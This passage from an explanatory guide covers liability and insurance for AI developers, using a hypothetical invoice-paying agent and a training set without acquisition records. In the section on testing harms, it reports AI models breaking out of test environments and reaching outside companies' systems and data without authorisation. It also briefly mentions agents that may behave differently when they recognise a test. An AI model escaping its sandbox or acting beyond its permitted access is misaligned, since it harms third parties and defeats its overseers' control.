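The calculation also depends on how Larkfield got its clean record. A single costly failure would have raised the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. If the testers fixed failures and repeated the same invoices until every run passed, the final record mainly shows that the fixes worked on those invoices. Larkfield should count only runs of the finished version on invoices it had not used before, and should disclose the earlier rounds of testing.

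Some of the 3,000 runs may also provide less evidence than others. If the agent found the correct payment in a leftover test file and copied it in 600 runs, those runs provide no evidence about how it reads an invoice, and the remaining 2,400 give a limit of 3/2,400, or 0.125%. If the testers made all 3,000 invoices from 50 templates and success depends mostly on the template, the evidence is closer to 50 independent runs, which would give a limit of 3/50, or 6%.

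The calculation assumes that test runs resemble real ones, which is usually false. Suppose 1% of real invoices are of a kind the testers never tried, such as skilled forgeries, and the agent fails on 5% of those. Customers would then suffer 500 costly failures a year from these invoices alone. Another 3 million clean runs on ordinary invoices would not reveal any of them. Larkfield would learn more from a few thousand invoices drawn at random from customers' files and a separate set from specialists paid to try to defraud the agent.

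Larkfield's entry for its evaluation gap might look like this:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions, with the dates of the tests |
| Known | 3,000 runs with no costly failure; an upper limit of 0.1% if real runs resemble the tests |
| Missing | How the agent handles forged invoices and changed bank details; whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
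| What would narrow the gap | Runs on a random sample of real invoices; attempted fraud by outside specialists; a trial in which staff approve every payment |
| Changed since the tests | Every new model version, tool and permission, with its date |
| Who could sue, and for what | Customers, for lost money or under an indemnity; outsiders whose systems or data the agent damages |
| Not yet checked | Whether the test system can reach a live bank account |

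### When the testing itself does harm

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later said it was investigating the effects on other third parties. In its continuing review, OpenAI found four compromised accounts at four other services, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

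The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had intended the test environment to have no internet connection, but they had misconfigured it. In the most serious incident, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another incident affected 15 outside systems that the model had not individually targeted and had no information about.

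The two companies had different degrees of warning. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. Until those signs appeared, the chance of an escape was at most an unverified gap. Afterwards it was much closer to a known defect, which would strengthen a claimant's argument that OpenAI should have stopped the tests.

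Anthropic said that neither it nor its partner had known about the open connection. But it listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. A claimant's lawyer could use this list to argue that Anthropic had been careless.

Anthropic had reached two victims by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion, though the earliest incident dated from April. Hugging Face, by contrast, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the company responsible for the harm held the main record of it. The firm advises businesses to require notice of such incidents in their contracts with model providers and testing vendors. An outsider with no contract has no such right to notice,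 but is also not bound by any cap on damages in the developer's contracts.

### How a failure becomes a claim

To win in *negligence*, a claimant has to show that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the loss. Larkfield could cite its 3,000 test runs as evidence of care, but a claimant could cite an entry that lists forged invoices as untested as evidence that Larkfield foresaw the danger. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly where the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Most of Larkfield's customers would lose only money, so their contracts matter more than negligence law.

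A claim for *breach of contract* depends on what the developer promised. If Larkfield promises to pay each approved invoice exactly once, a double payment breaks the promise no matter how carefully Larkfield tested the agent. If it promises only reasonable care, the customer has to prove carelessness. Contracts also limit what the customer can recover. Suppose a customer loses $300,000 and its contract caps claims at the annual fee of $50,000. If the cap holds, Larkfield owes $50,000. A seller can go further and leave the loss with the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan does this with its AI agent.

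An *indemnity* can make Larkfield pay for harm to people it has never dealt with. If the agent sends one supplier's confidential bank details to another, the first supplier may sue the customer, and the customer may then claim the money from Larkfield. Depending on the wording, Larkfield may owe it even if it took every reasonable precaution. Contracts often exempt indemnities from the general cap on liability, so a leak could cost Larkfield far more than a double payment that caused the same loss.

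*Product liability* applies when a defective product injures someone or damages property. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, though in the United States the rules vary by state and design-defect arguments often depend on what the maker could reasonably have done. Families have combined product liability and negligence claims in wrongful-death suits over chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

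The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If a court accepts that a developer cut its testing short, the missing tests help support the claim against it.

Trout and colleagues see these suits as a sign that the worst AI losses are getting worse, compared with 2022, when notable incidents included chatbots inventing refund policies. Their evidence is a set of individual cases, so it does not show how often such losses occur. Larkfield's invoice agent is much less likely to contribute to a death than a chatbot that teenagers confide in, so an underwriter should be wary of applying one rate to both.

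### The EU Product Liability Directive

The Florida judge had to decide whether an app could count as a product, but new European law explicitly treats software as one. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers software, including AI systems, whether the user installs it or accesses it over the internet (recital 13, as reproduced by Lexaris). A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

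The Directive matters less to Larkfield than to a company that sells a chatbot to the public. Only natural persons can claim, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and ActuIA's summary says the Directive covers harm to people rather than lost money. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. The Directive allows compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work at all. A person could therefore have a claim if an agent deletes their family photographs.

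A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider its ability to keep learning after release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release. Legal 500 explains that this defence is unavailable if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. That control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Many AI developers will keep this control for the life of the product.

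Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. Germany's new law lets courts order disclosure from third parties too, such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A developer may even have to compile an explanation that did not previously exist. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A court could order Larkfield to produce its gap entries. Having an in-house lawyer write them may not keep them confidential, since many EU countries do not protect in-house legal advice, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns.

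Most EU countries allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Where evaluation gaps are at issue, this defence might help a developer whose model had a fault that no known testing method could have detected, but it should not help one that skipped an available test. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether.

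A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Liability generally ends after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A chatbot released in 2027 could therefore still lead to a claim in 2036, and the claims-made policy in force that year would have to cover it.

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December". *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", but some legal guides still give the old wording. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. An underwriter therefore needs the release date of each product, and of any update large enough to count as a new one.

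Some EU countries have not yet written the Directive into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith, and Germany published its law on October 27. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), and Matheson reported the same day that Ireland had not published a draft. Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the Directive itself, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on October 8 that strict product liability should cover software and AI, but the proposal is still out for consultation.

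The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation and a debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not cover such harm, since a model still being tested is arguably neither on the market nor in service.

Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since September 30, lets courts presume causation in claims for harm from AI systems, subject to rebuttal, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also gives the injured person a direct claim against the liability insurer, so an insurer that covers an AI developer's Italian business may be the defendant.

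## Deciding whether a known gap can be insured

Insurance pays for losses that depend on chance, so whether Larkfield can insure against its two known gaps depends mostly on what it knows about the possible losses. An underwriter might object that Larkfield already knows about the gaps, but it knows only that certain facts are missing, not whether it has wronged an author or whether its agent will lose a customer's money.

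### Fortuity and the known-loss rule

A loss is *fortuitous* if, as far as the parties know when cover begins, it may or may not happen. The uncertainty can be about the past. Marine insurers used to cover ships "lost or not lost", because neither side knew whether an overdue ship had already sunk. California's Insurance Code allows insurance against any "contingent or unknown event, whether past or future". Larkfield's uncertainty is also about the past, because it does not know where it got its 20,000 works.

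The known-loss rule limits which known gaps can be insured. The California Supreme Court's *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995) is a leading decision on how the rule applies to liability insurance. Montrose made the pesticide DDT and had paid a haulier to take its chemical waste to a state-licensed dump. On August 31, 1982, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Montrose that it might have to help pay for the clean-up. Montrose's first policy with the insurer Admiral began six weeks later. After Montrose was sued, Admiral argued that it owed no defence because the loss had been in progress when Montrose bought the policy. The trial judge agreed, on the grounds that Montrose had known its liability was "likely".

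The Supreme Court held that Montrose could insure itself even though it knew a lawsuit was more likely than not. A liability policy covers what the insured has to pay other people, so the insured cannot buy cover for a "known liability". Montrose could still buy cover as long as it was uncertain what damage would occur during the policy period and whether Montrose would be liable for it, and no legal obligation to pay yet existed.

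Larkfield has received no such letter, so it is in a better position than Montrose on this test. However, the pollution was still spreading while Admiral's policies ran, whereas Larkfield finished copying its books before it applied for cover. Justice Baxter, one of the judges, thought this kind of difference could matter. He agreed with the result but objected that the majority's reasoning, read literally, would let a wrongdoer buy insurance after the harm was complete, right up to the final judgment. In his view, the harmful act and the resulting damage must themselves be uncertain or unknown when cover begins.

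Both views allow cover for Larkfield's missing records, because Larkfield does not know whether it did anything wrong. If Larkfield found proof that the books were pirated, the majority's test could still allow cover until a court found Larkfield liable, but Baxter's would not allow it for harm that Larkfield knew it had already done.

The law on training adds to the uncertainty. US trial judges had split two to one in favour of fair use by July 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026). *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge who rejected the defence sent two questions to the appeal court and called them "hard". An insurer would struggle to show that a developer knew it was liable for training on books when judges disagree about whether such training is fair use.

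### Where the rule is stricter

Illinois uses a test that is easier for insurers to meet. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Outboard Marine Corp. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance* (1992) that a loss is uninsurable if the insured knows, or has reason to know, of a "substantial probability" that it will happen. In February 1976, the EPA had ordered Outboard Marine to deal with chemicals it was discharging near Lake Michigan, describing an "imminent and substantial danger". A policy that began in March did not cover that pollution. For policies that began before the order, the court wanted a trial on what the company had known.

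Pennsylvania courts have also applied the rule against an insured. Environmental Law Reporter's *Rohm & Haas Co. v. Continental Cas. Co* summarises an appeal over a site that a manufacturer added to its liability policy while the site was still producing arsenic waste. The jury found for the insurer, the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the appeal court reversed the judge's decision.

Even in Illinois, a company can know about a risk without knowing about a loss. A railway lawyer's memo predicted that hearing-loss claims would become a major problem, but an appeal court there refused to treat it as conclusive proof of a known loss. The judges worried that the opposite ruling would discourage companies from researching safety. Larkfield's description of its gaps is more like the lawyer's memo than the EPA's order.

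The Illinois known-loss rule also does not apply if the parties agree to cover the loss. In a 2011 dispute over an explosion at a crystal factory, a federal court in Illinois went further and held that the rule did not apply because the insurer had known as much about the danger as the insured, according to National Law Review's *Court Finds Insurer's Knowledge of Potential Liability Precludes Application*. That case concerned property insurance, but it suggests that a developer strengthens its position by telling the underwriter everything it knows.

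Insurers can also write a stricter rule into the policy. PropertyCasualty360's *Montrose endorsement* (2020) explains that ISO, which drafts standard US policies, responded to Montrose by adding a known-loss provision to its general liability form. The provision concerns bodily injury and property damage that the insured knew about before the policy began. It matters more to a company whose chatbot has already harmed users than to Larkfield, whose likely claimants would have lost money or copyright income.

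### Prior-knowledge exclusions

Most claims-made policies exclude claims that the insured should have foreseen. The exclusion typically applies if the claim arises from an act or circumstance that the insured knew about before a stated date, and a reasonable person would have expected it to lead to a claim. This can remove cover that the known-loss rule would allow. In Montrose, Admiral relied on an earlier case in which the policy excluded losses from "any known pre-existing conditions". The court did not follow that case because Admiral's policies contained no such exclusion.

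Small changes in the exclusion's wording can decide whether Larkfield has any cover for its books. If the exclusion applies to circumstances that *could* lead to a claim, it almost certainly includes 20,000 copyrighted works with no receipts. If it applies only to circumstances that a reasonable person *would* expect to lead to a claim, Larkfield has a good argument that the books fall outside it. Larkfield should also ask the insurer to count only the knowledge of a few named people, such as the chief executive, the general counsel and the head of data. Otherwise, one engineer's remark to another could count as the company's knowledge. Insurance for the sale of a company has a similar exclusion, based on what the buyer's deal team knew.

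The knowledge date matters at every renewal. Suppose Larkfield finds a worrying message in June 2027, renews its policy in January 2028, and an author sues in March 2028. The 2027 policy doesn't pay, because nobody claimed that year. If the renewal moves the knowledge date forward to January 2028, the new policy doesn't pay either. Larkfield can prevent this by keeping the original date at each renewal. Many policies also let the insured report a circumstance before any claim arrives, and then treat a later claim as made in the year of the report.

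### Wilful acts and punitive damages

*Section 533* of the California Insurance Code (2023) frees insurers from paying for harm the policyholder causes by a "wilful act", but not for harm caused by negligence. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. According to Blank Rome's *California's Bar on Coverage for Willful Acts under Insurance Code Section 533*, the rule bars the insurer from paying damages but not defence costs, and it generally does not apply to reckless or grossly negligent conduct.

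"Wilful" can mean different things in copyright law and insurance law. A court could find that Larkfield infringed copyright wilfully because it recklessly ignored the risk, and Larkfield could still argue that section 533 does not apply to recklessness. It would lose that argument if its managers knew the books were pirated and told staff to download them anyway.

A wilful act can also bar cover for other claims. Hasan's *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage* describes a 2023 case in which a talent agency faced several allegations, only one of which was necessarily wilful. The federal court held that section 533 barred cover for all of them because they were inseparably intertwined. An insurer could try the same argument against Larkfield if an author sued over both a knowing download and an accidental copy in the model's output.

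A ruling on Meta's insurance goes beyond section 533. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge applying California law held that insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over the harm its platforms allegedly cause children. Meta's general liability policies covered injuries from an "accident", and the judge held that features designed to keep users engaged were deliberate. Some of the lawsuits alleged negligence, but Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* explains that the judge considered the underlying business decisions rather than that label.

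Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) criticises the ruling. The law firm points out that most courts treat a deliberate act as an accident if the insured neither expected nor intended the result, and it sees no clear reason to treat software differently from other products. The ruling was still open to appeal when the firm wrote in March. If other courts follow it, an insurer could argue that releasing an agent without testing it on forged invoices was a deliberate business decision too. Larkfield would be safer with an E&O policy that covers negligent acts, errors and omissions and doesn't require an accident.

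*Punitive damages* punish the wrongdoer and go beyond compensating the victim. California does not let insurers pay them, though many other states do, at least in some circumstances. Copyright claimants usually seek statutory damages instead, and it is less clear whether part of a large statutory award counts as punishment. The Illinois Supreme Court held that damages of $500 per violation under a federal law on unsolicited calls and faxes were remedial and therefore insurable, according to *Survey of Illinois Law* (2014). That reasoning supports cover for ordinary statutory damages, but an insurer could argue that any amount above the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work is punishment for wilful infringement.

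The argument would matter most in a dispute over a small number of works. If a court awarded $150,000 for each of 100 works, the total would be $15m, and the insurer would pay $10m after Larkfield's $5m retention. If only the first $30,000 for each work were insurable, the insurable total would be $3m, which is less than the retention, so the insurer would pay nothing.

California also forbids insurance for fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases and in some cases that public prosecutors bring, such as those over unfair competition or false advertising (Insurance Code section 533.5). If the state's attorney general sued Larkfield for advertising the agent as safer than it was, Larkfield would have to pay any penalty itself.

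### What the applicant must disclose

An applicant that wins on the known-loss rule must still tell the insurer what it knows. Montrose had informed another insurer about the allegations against it, but had not told Admiral about the EPA's letter. The Supreme Court left open whether Montrose should have told Admiral, and noted that in California even unintentional concealment entitles an insurer to *rescind* the policy, or cancel it as if it had never existed.

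In the United States, an insurer can generally rescind a policy if the applicant misstated or concealed a material fact. The main test of materiality is whether the underwriter would have accepted the risk if it had known the truth, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*. The broker adds that the fact must matter to the insured risk but need not relate to the claim. If Larkfield falsely stated that it had licences for its books, the insurer might therefore be able to rescind the whole policy after a customer's claim about a double payment. Some states, however, require the insurer to prove that the applicant meant to deceive it or that the false answer contributed to the loss.

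Britain has a more graduated system. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a *fair presentation of the risk*. It has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer the need to ask more questions. It ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, so a developer that never opened its own purchase records could break this duty without lying. In California, by contrast, concealment depends on what the applicant actually knew.

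If the presentation was unfair, the British remedy depends on how the applicant behaved and on what the insurer would otherwise have done:

| Situation | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|
| The breach was deliberate or reckless | Treat the policy as void and keep the premium |
| The breach was innocent or careless, and the insurer would have refused the risk | Treat the policy as void, but return the premium |
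| The insurer would have added a term | Apply the term as if it had always been in the policy |
| The insurer would have charged more | Reduce the claim payment in proportion |

In all four situations, the insurer must show that a fair presentation would have changed its decision. Suppose Larkfield carelessly left out a fact and so paid only 60% of the premium the insurer would have charged. On an $18m loss, the insurer would normally pay $13m after the retention, but it could reduce this to 60%, or $7.8m. Larkfield would have to pay the other $5.2m as well as its $5m retention.

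### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022. Travelers required it to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. In March, the company's president signed a statement about its use of MFA. The policy began on April 4 with a limit of $1m, and criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. It was apparently the company's second such attack in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022).

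Travelers investigated the claim and concluded that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its server or other systems. Travelers sued on July 6, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known this, as Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported. On August 26 the two companies asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning. ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2022).

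Because ICS agreed to the rescission, no court decided whether its statement was false or material. The case is a weak precedent, but it shows how easily an applicant can lose its cover. ICS did use MFA, but not everywhere the statement said it did. A developer could make the same mistake by answering yes to "Do you test your agent before release?" when it has tested only some of what the agent does.

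If ICS had truthfully answered "we don't know", the insurer might have refused cover or charged more, but it could not have rescinded the policy over that answer. The same is true for Larkfield. Breaking an insurance condition after cover begins usually has narrower consequences than giving a false answer in the application.

### Five versions of the example

The table applies these rules to Larkfield's present position and to four variations on it.

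| What Larkfield knows | Insurable? |
|---|---|
| It has no acquisition records for the 20,000 works | Yes, if the prior-knowledge exclusion does not apply to the disclosed gap |
| An engineer's message says the files came from a pirate library | No for claims about acquiring or keeping those files; possibly for other claims |
| A rights-holder has complained in writing | No for that complaint and related claims; yes for unrelated works |
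| It has never tested whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details | Yes |
| The agent failed a test and Larkfield did not repair it | No, until Larkfield repairs and retests it |

**No acquisition records.** Larkfield does not know whether it obtained the books unlawfully, whether anyone will sue or how a court would rule. This uncertainty passes the test in Montrose, and probably the stricter one in Illinois. The answer could change as Larkfield investigates. If complete accounts showed no payments for the books, and no library or publisher had supplied the files, an Illinois court might decide that Larkfield had reason to know a loss was probable.

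The engineer's message may be wrong, since the engineer may have been guessing. Larkfield can check it by comparing the files with the pirate library's catalogue, and until it does, the underwriter should assume that the message is true. If it is true, fair use would be little help, because in Bartz pirated copies infringed copyright whether or not Anthropic used them for training (*Insuring Intellectual Property*, National Law Review, 2025). Montrose might still permit cover in California because no court has found Larkfield liable. But at the Bartz settlement rate the works would cost $60m, so an insurer would lose the full $25m limit and has no good reason to sell the cover.

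The date of the engineer's message also matters. A message written before the download suggests that someone at Larkfield knew what they were doing, while one written three years later shows only what Larkfield has since learned. Section 533 concerns the insured's own wilful act, so Larkfield could also argue that an engineer acted without its managers' knowledge. An underwriter might still cover claims that the model's output copies the books, but the policy should name those claims expressly because of the talent agency case.

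The written complaint to Larkfield does not establish liability, just as the EPA's letter to Montrose did not. But many policies count a written demand for money as a claim, and a new claims-made policy would not cover a claim made before it began. Larkfield should therefore report the letter under its current policy before that policy expires. Policies also commonly treat related claims as a single claim made on the date of the first. If the letter concerns 40 books and all 20,000 works came from the same source, a new insurer could argue that every later lawsuit falls under the old policy.

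Larkfield could still seek insurance against that particular dispute. *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (Skidmore, 2026) describes *contingent* cover, which limits a company's losses from intellectual-property litigation that has already begun. The known-loss rule is less of an obstacle because the underwriter studies the dispute before pricing the cover.

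If nobody has tried to make the agent change a supplier's bank details, Larkfield does not know whether the agent can do it. Any loss would be in the future and would depend on someone giving the agent that instruction. Failing to test may be careless, but liability insurance exists to cover carelessness. The underwriter can ask for a test before cover begins or offer a lower limit for this kind of loss.

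Suppose Larkfield tests the agent on 200 forged invoices, the agent pays six, and Larkfield releases it unchanged. If customers receive 1,000 similar forgeries a year, Larkfield should expect the agent to pay about 30 of them. If each forgery has an independent 3% chance of succeeding, the probability that none succeeds is 0.97^1,000, which is less than one in a trillion. Larkfield can be practically sure that at least one customer will lose money, although it cannot tell which.

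At $100,000 each, 30 failures would cost $3m, which falls within Larkfield's $5m retention. But six failures in 200 are also consistent with a true rate of about 6.4%, which would produce 64 failures and a $6.4m loss, above the retention. Fraudsters who discover which forgeries work would also send more of them. The underwriter should exclude payments on forged invoices until Larkfield has repaired the agent and tested it on new forgeries. The insurer can still cover the agent's other work.

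### Wording the disclosure

Larkfield's disclosure should tell the underwriter what it has found and where it looked, without guessing at the rest. For the books, it could write:

> Larkfield trained its current model on files of the 20,000 works listed in the schedule. It has not found records showing who obtained the files, when, from where or under what licence. Between the dates below, the named staff searched the accounts, download logs and messages listed in the schedule, but not the other sources listed there. Larkfield does not know whether it obtained the files lawfully, and makes no statement that it did or did not. On the date below, Larkfield asked its chief executive, general counsel and head of data whether they knew of any complaint about these works, and none did.

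For the agent, it could write:

> Larkfield ran the version described below 3,000 times and found no costly failures. The runs included no forged invoices or requests to change bank details. Larkfield does not know how the agent would handle either, and does not state that the test results predict how often the agent will fail when customers use it.

Adding "We have no reason to believe that the files infringe copyright" to the first statement would make it hard to defend, because the missing receipts are such a reason. Adding "The files are probably pirated" would claim more than Larkfield knows and give a future claimant a damaging document. Larkfield must update both statements if it learns anything new before the policy begins.

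Disclosure creates a problem of its own. It protects Larkfield from rescission, but it also proves that Larkfield knew about the gap, which is what a prior-knowledge exclusion requires. If the exclusion stays as it is, Larkfield could pay for a policy that excludes the very risk it disclosed. Larkfield should therefore ask the insurer to attach the statements to the policy and add a term such as this:

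> The insurer has received the attached statements. The prior-knowledge exclusion does not apply to a claim merely because the insured knew the facts disclosed in them.

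## Choosing liability cover, and covering what insurers will not

Attaching the disclosures to the policy helps Larkfield only if the policy covers the kind of claim that the disclosed gaps lead to. No single policy covers every such claim. Insurers usually classify a claim by what the claimant alleges rather than by the technology involved, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, the law firm Fenwick's guide for policyholders. One faulty agent can therefore lead to claims that fall under several policies, or under none.

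### The policies a developer may already have

*Technology E&O* insurance covers claims that an error in the developer's product or service cost someone money. It suits Larkfield's agent, because a customer whose invoice the agent pays twice loses only money. The usual obstacle is the *contractual liability exclusion*, which removes cover for liability that the insured has only because it agreed to it in a contract. If Larkfield promises to refund twice the amount of any mistaken payment, the insurer may cover the lost money but not the extra. National Law Review warns that insurers may also argue that relying on an AI system's output is not a "professional service". For an author's claim, the more likely obstacle is an intellectual-property exclusion. Some E&O policies exclude only patent and trade-secret claims, while others also exclude copyright claims.

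*Media liability* insurance covers claims over what a company publishes, such as defamation or copyright infringement. It might pay if Larkfield's model reproduced a book for a user, provided the policy treats the model's output as Larkfield's own content. It is a poor fit for copying during training, because that happens before Larkfield publishes anything. A separate *intellectual property* policy can cover that copying, but it normally excludes infringement the insured knew about.

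*Cyber* insurance covers losses from a security or privacy failure. Fenwick considers it currently the most stable source of cover for AI losses. It could pay if Larkfield's agent leaked a supplier's bank details, but a double payment involves no intruder or leak. National Law Review notes that a cyber policy may cover attacks but not a model's own mistakes. An exclusion for collecting data unlawfully is the likely obstacle to cover for claims about personal data in the training set.

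*Commercial general liability* (CGL) insurance covers accidental bodily injury and property damage, as well as other wrongs known as personal and advertising injury. These include copyright infringement in the insured's own advertisements, but the standard form excludes most other copyright infringement. A developer that copied books to train a model, rather than to advertise, therefore has a weak argument for cover. A chatbot maker has a better argument if a user is physically harmed, although the ruling against Meta shows how an insurer could reply that the product's design was deliberate.

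*Directors and officers* (D&O) insurance protects managers against claims about how they ran the company, and often protects the company itself when shareholders sue. It could cover claims by investors that Larkfield had exaggerated its testing, as Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests for companies that overstate their AI's capabilities. It would not normally cover claims by authors or customers, because D&O policies often exclude claims about professional services, and private companies' policies often exclude intellectual property claims too. According to the Hindustan Times, the venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internally reported safety problem to deny D&O cover. If insurers did this, managers would have a reason to discourage such reports.

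For Larkfield, the choice comes down to this:

| Claim | Policy to try first | What Larkfield should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An author sues over how Larkfield obtained or copied a book | Intellectual property, or E&O that includes copyright | Wording that names acquisition and training |
| The model reproduces a book for a user | Media liability or E&O | Wording that treats the model's output as Larkfield's content |
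| The agent pays the wrong supplier | E&O | Cover for liability under Larkfield's standard customer contract |
| The agent leaks a supplier's bank details | Cyber | Cover for leaks that involve no intruder |
| Investors say Larkfield exaggerated its testing | D&O | No AI exclusion |

Some claims will still go unpaid because each insurer says the other's policy applies. If the agent leaks bank details, the cyber insurer may call the leak a faulty service, and the E&O insurer may call it a privacy breach. Larkfield can reduce this risk by buying both kinds of cover in one policy from one insurer.

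### How insurers exclude AI

Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered by policies of this kind, the Hindustan Times reports. Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly, mostly by adding exclusions.

ISO, owned by the data company Verisk, introduced three optional *endorsements* (amendments to a standard policy), effective January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them in full.

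| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three forms use the same definition. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. Larkfield's agent fits this definition because it writes plans and payment instructions. But Larkfield would lose little cover under the forms, because general liability insurance would not have paid for a mistaken payment or for copying in training anyway. A company whose chatbot had harmed its users would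 lose much more cover.

PropertyCasualty360 says that ISO's general liability policies never contemplated these losses, yet it also expects the endorsements generally to reduce cover. Policyholders can use that tension because courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the loss, as Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes. Many general liability policies are *occurrence-based*, which means that the policy in force when the injury happened is the one that applies. A chatbot maker sued in 2027 over an injury in 2024 could therefore claim under its 2024 policy, which probably has no AI exclusion.

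The insurer W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is far more dangerous for Larkfield because it applies to E&O and D&O policies, as well as to cover for people who run employee benefit plans. It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged development, deployment or use of AI. It also removes cover for claims over statements about AI or breaches of AI laws, and for demands that the company investigate AI risks. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which, read literally, includes a spam filter. Training a model is development and running an agent is deployment, so an E&O policy with this exclusion would cover neither of Larkfield's gaps.

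Other definitions are less clear. According to The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers’ exclusions* (2025), Cincinnati Financial took an international definition written to include all AI and added a phrase that seems to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual's definition was circular. Presenters quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* noted that definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from those it gets from suppliers.

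### Why "arising out of" is wider than "for"

A small difference in the words that introduce an exclusion can matter as much as its definition of AI. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output, which can apply to losses with only an incidental link to AI.

Suppose a Larkfield salesperson uses a chatbot to draft a contract, the chatbot gets the price wrong, and the customer sues to recover the overcharge. An exclusion of claims *for* the failure of an AI system would probably not apply, because the claim is for an overcharge. But the overcharge arose out of the chatbot's mistake, so the insurer could rely on the wider wording, even though the claim has nothing to do with the product Larkfield sells. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives a similar example of a builder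 who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

Some insurers go further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion of claims "in any way involving" generative AI, although the exclusion applies only when the insured itself used the AI.

Courts may not apply these exclusions as broadly as they are written. Policyholder Pulse points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, and have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit combines excluded and covered allegations, an insurer with a duty to defend must generally defend the whole suit. Courts have also refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the policy's promised cover. This argument is unusually strong for an AI developer, because an E&O policy that excludes all AI would cover almost nothing the developer does.

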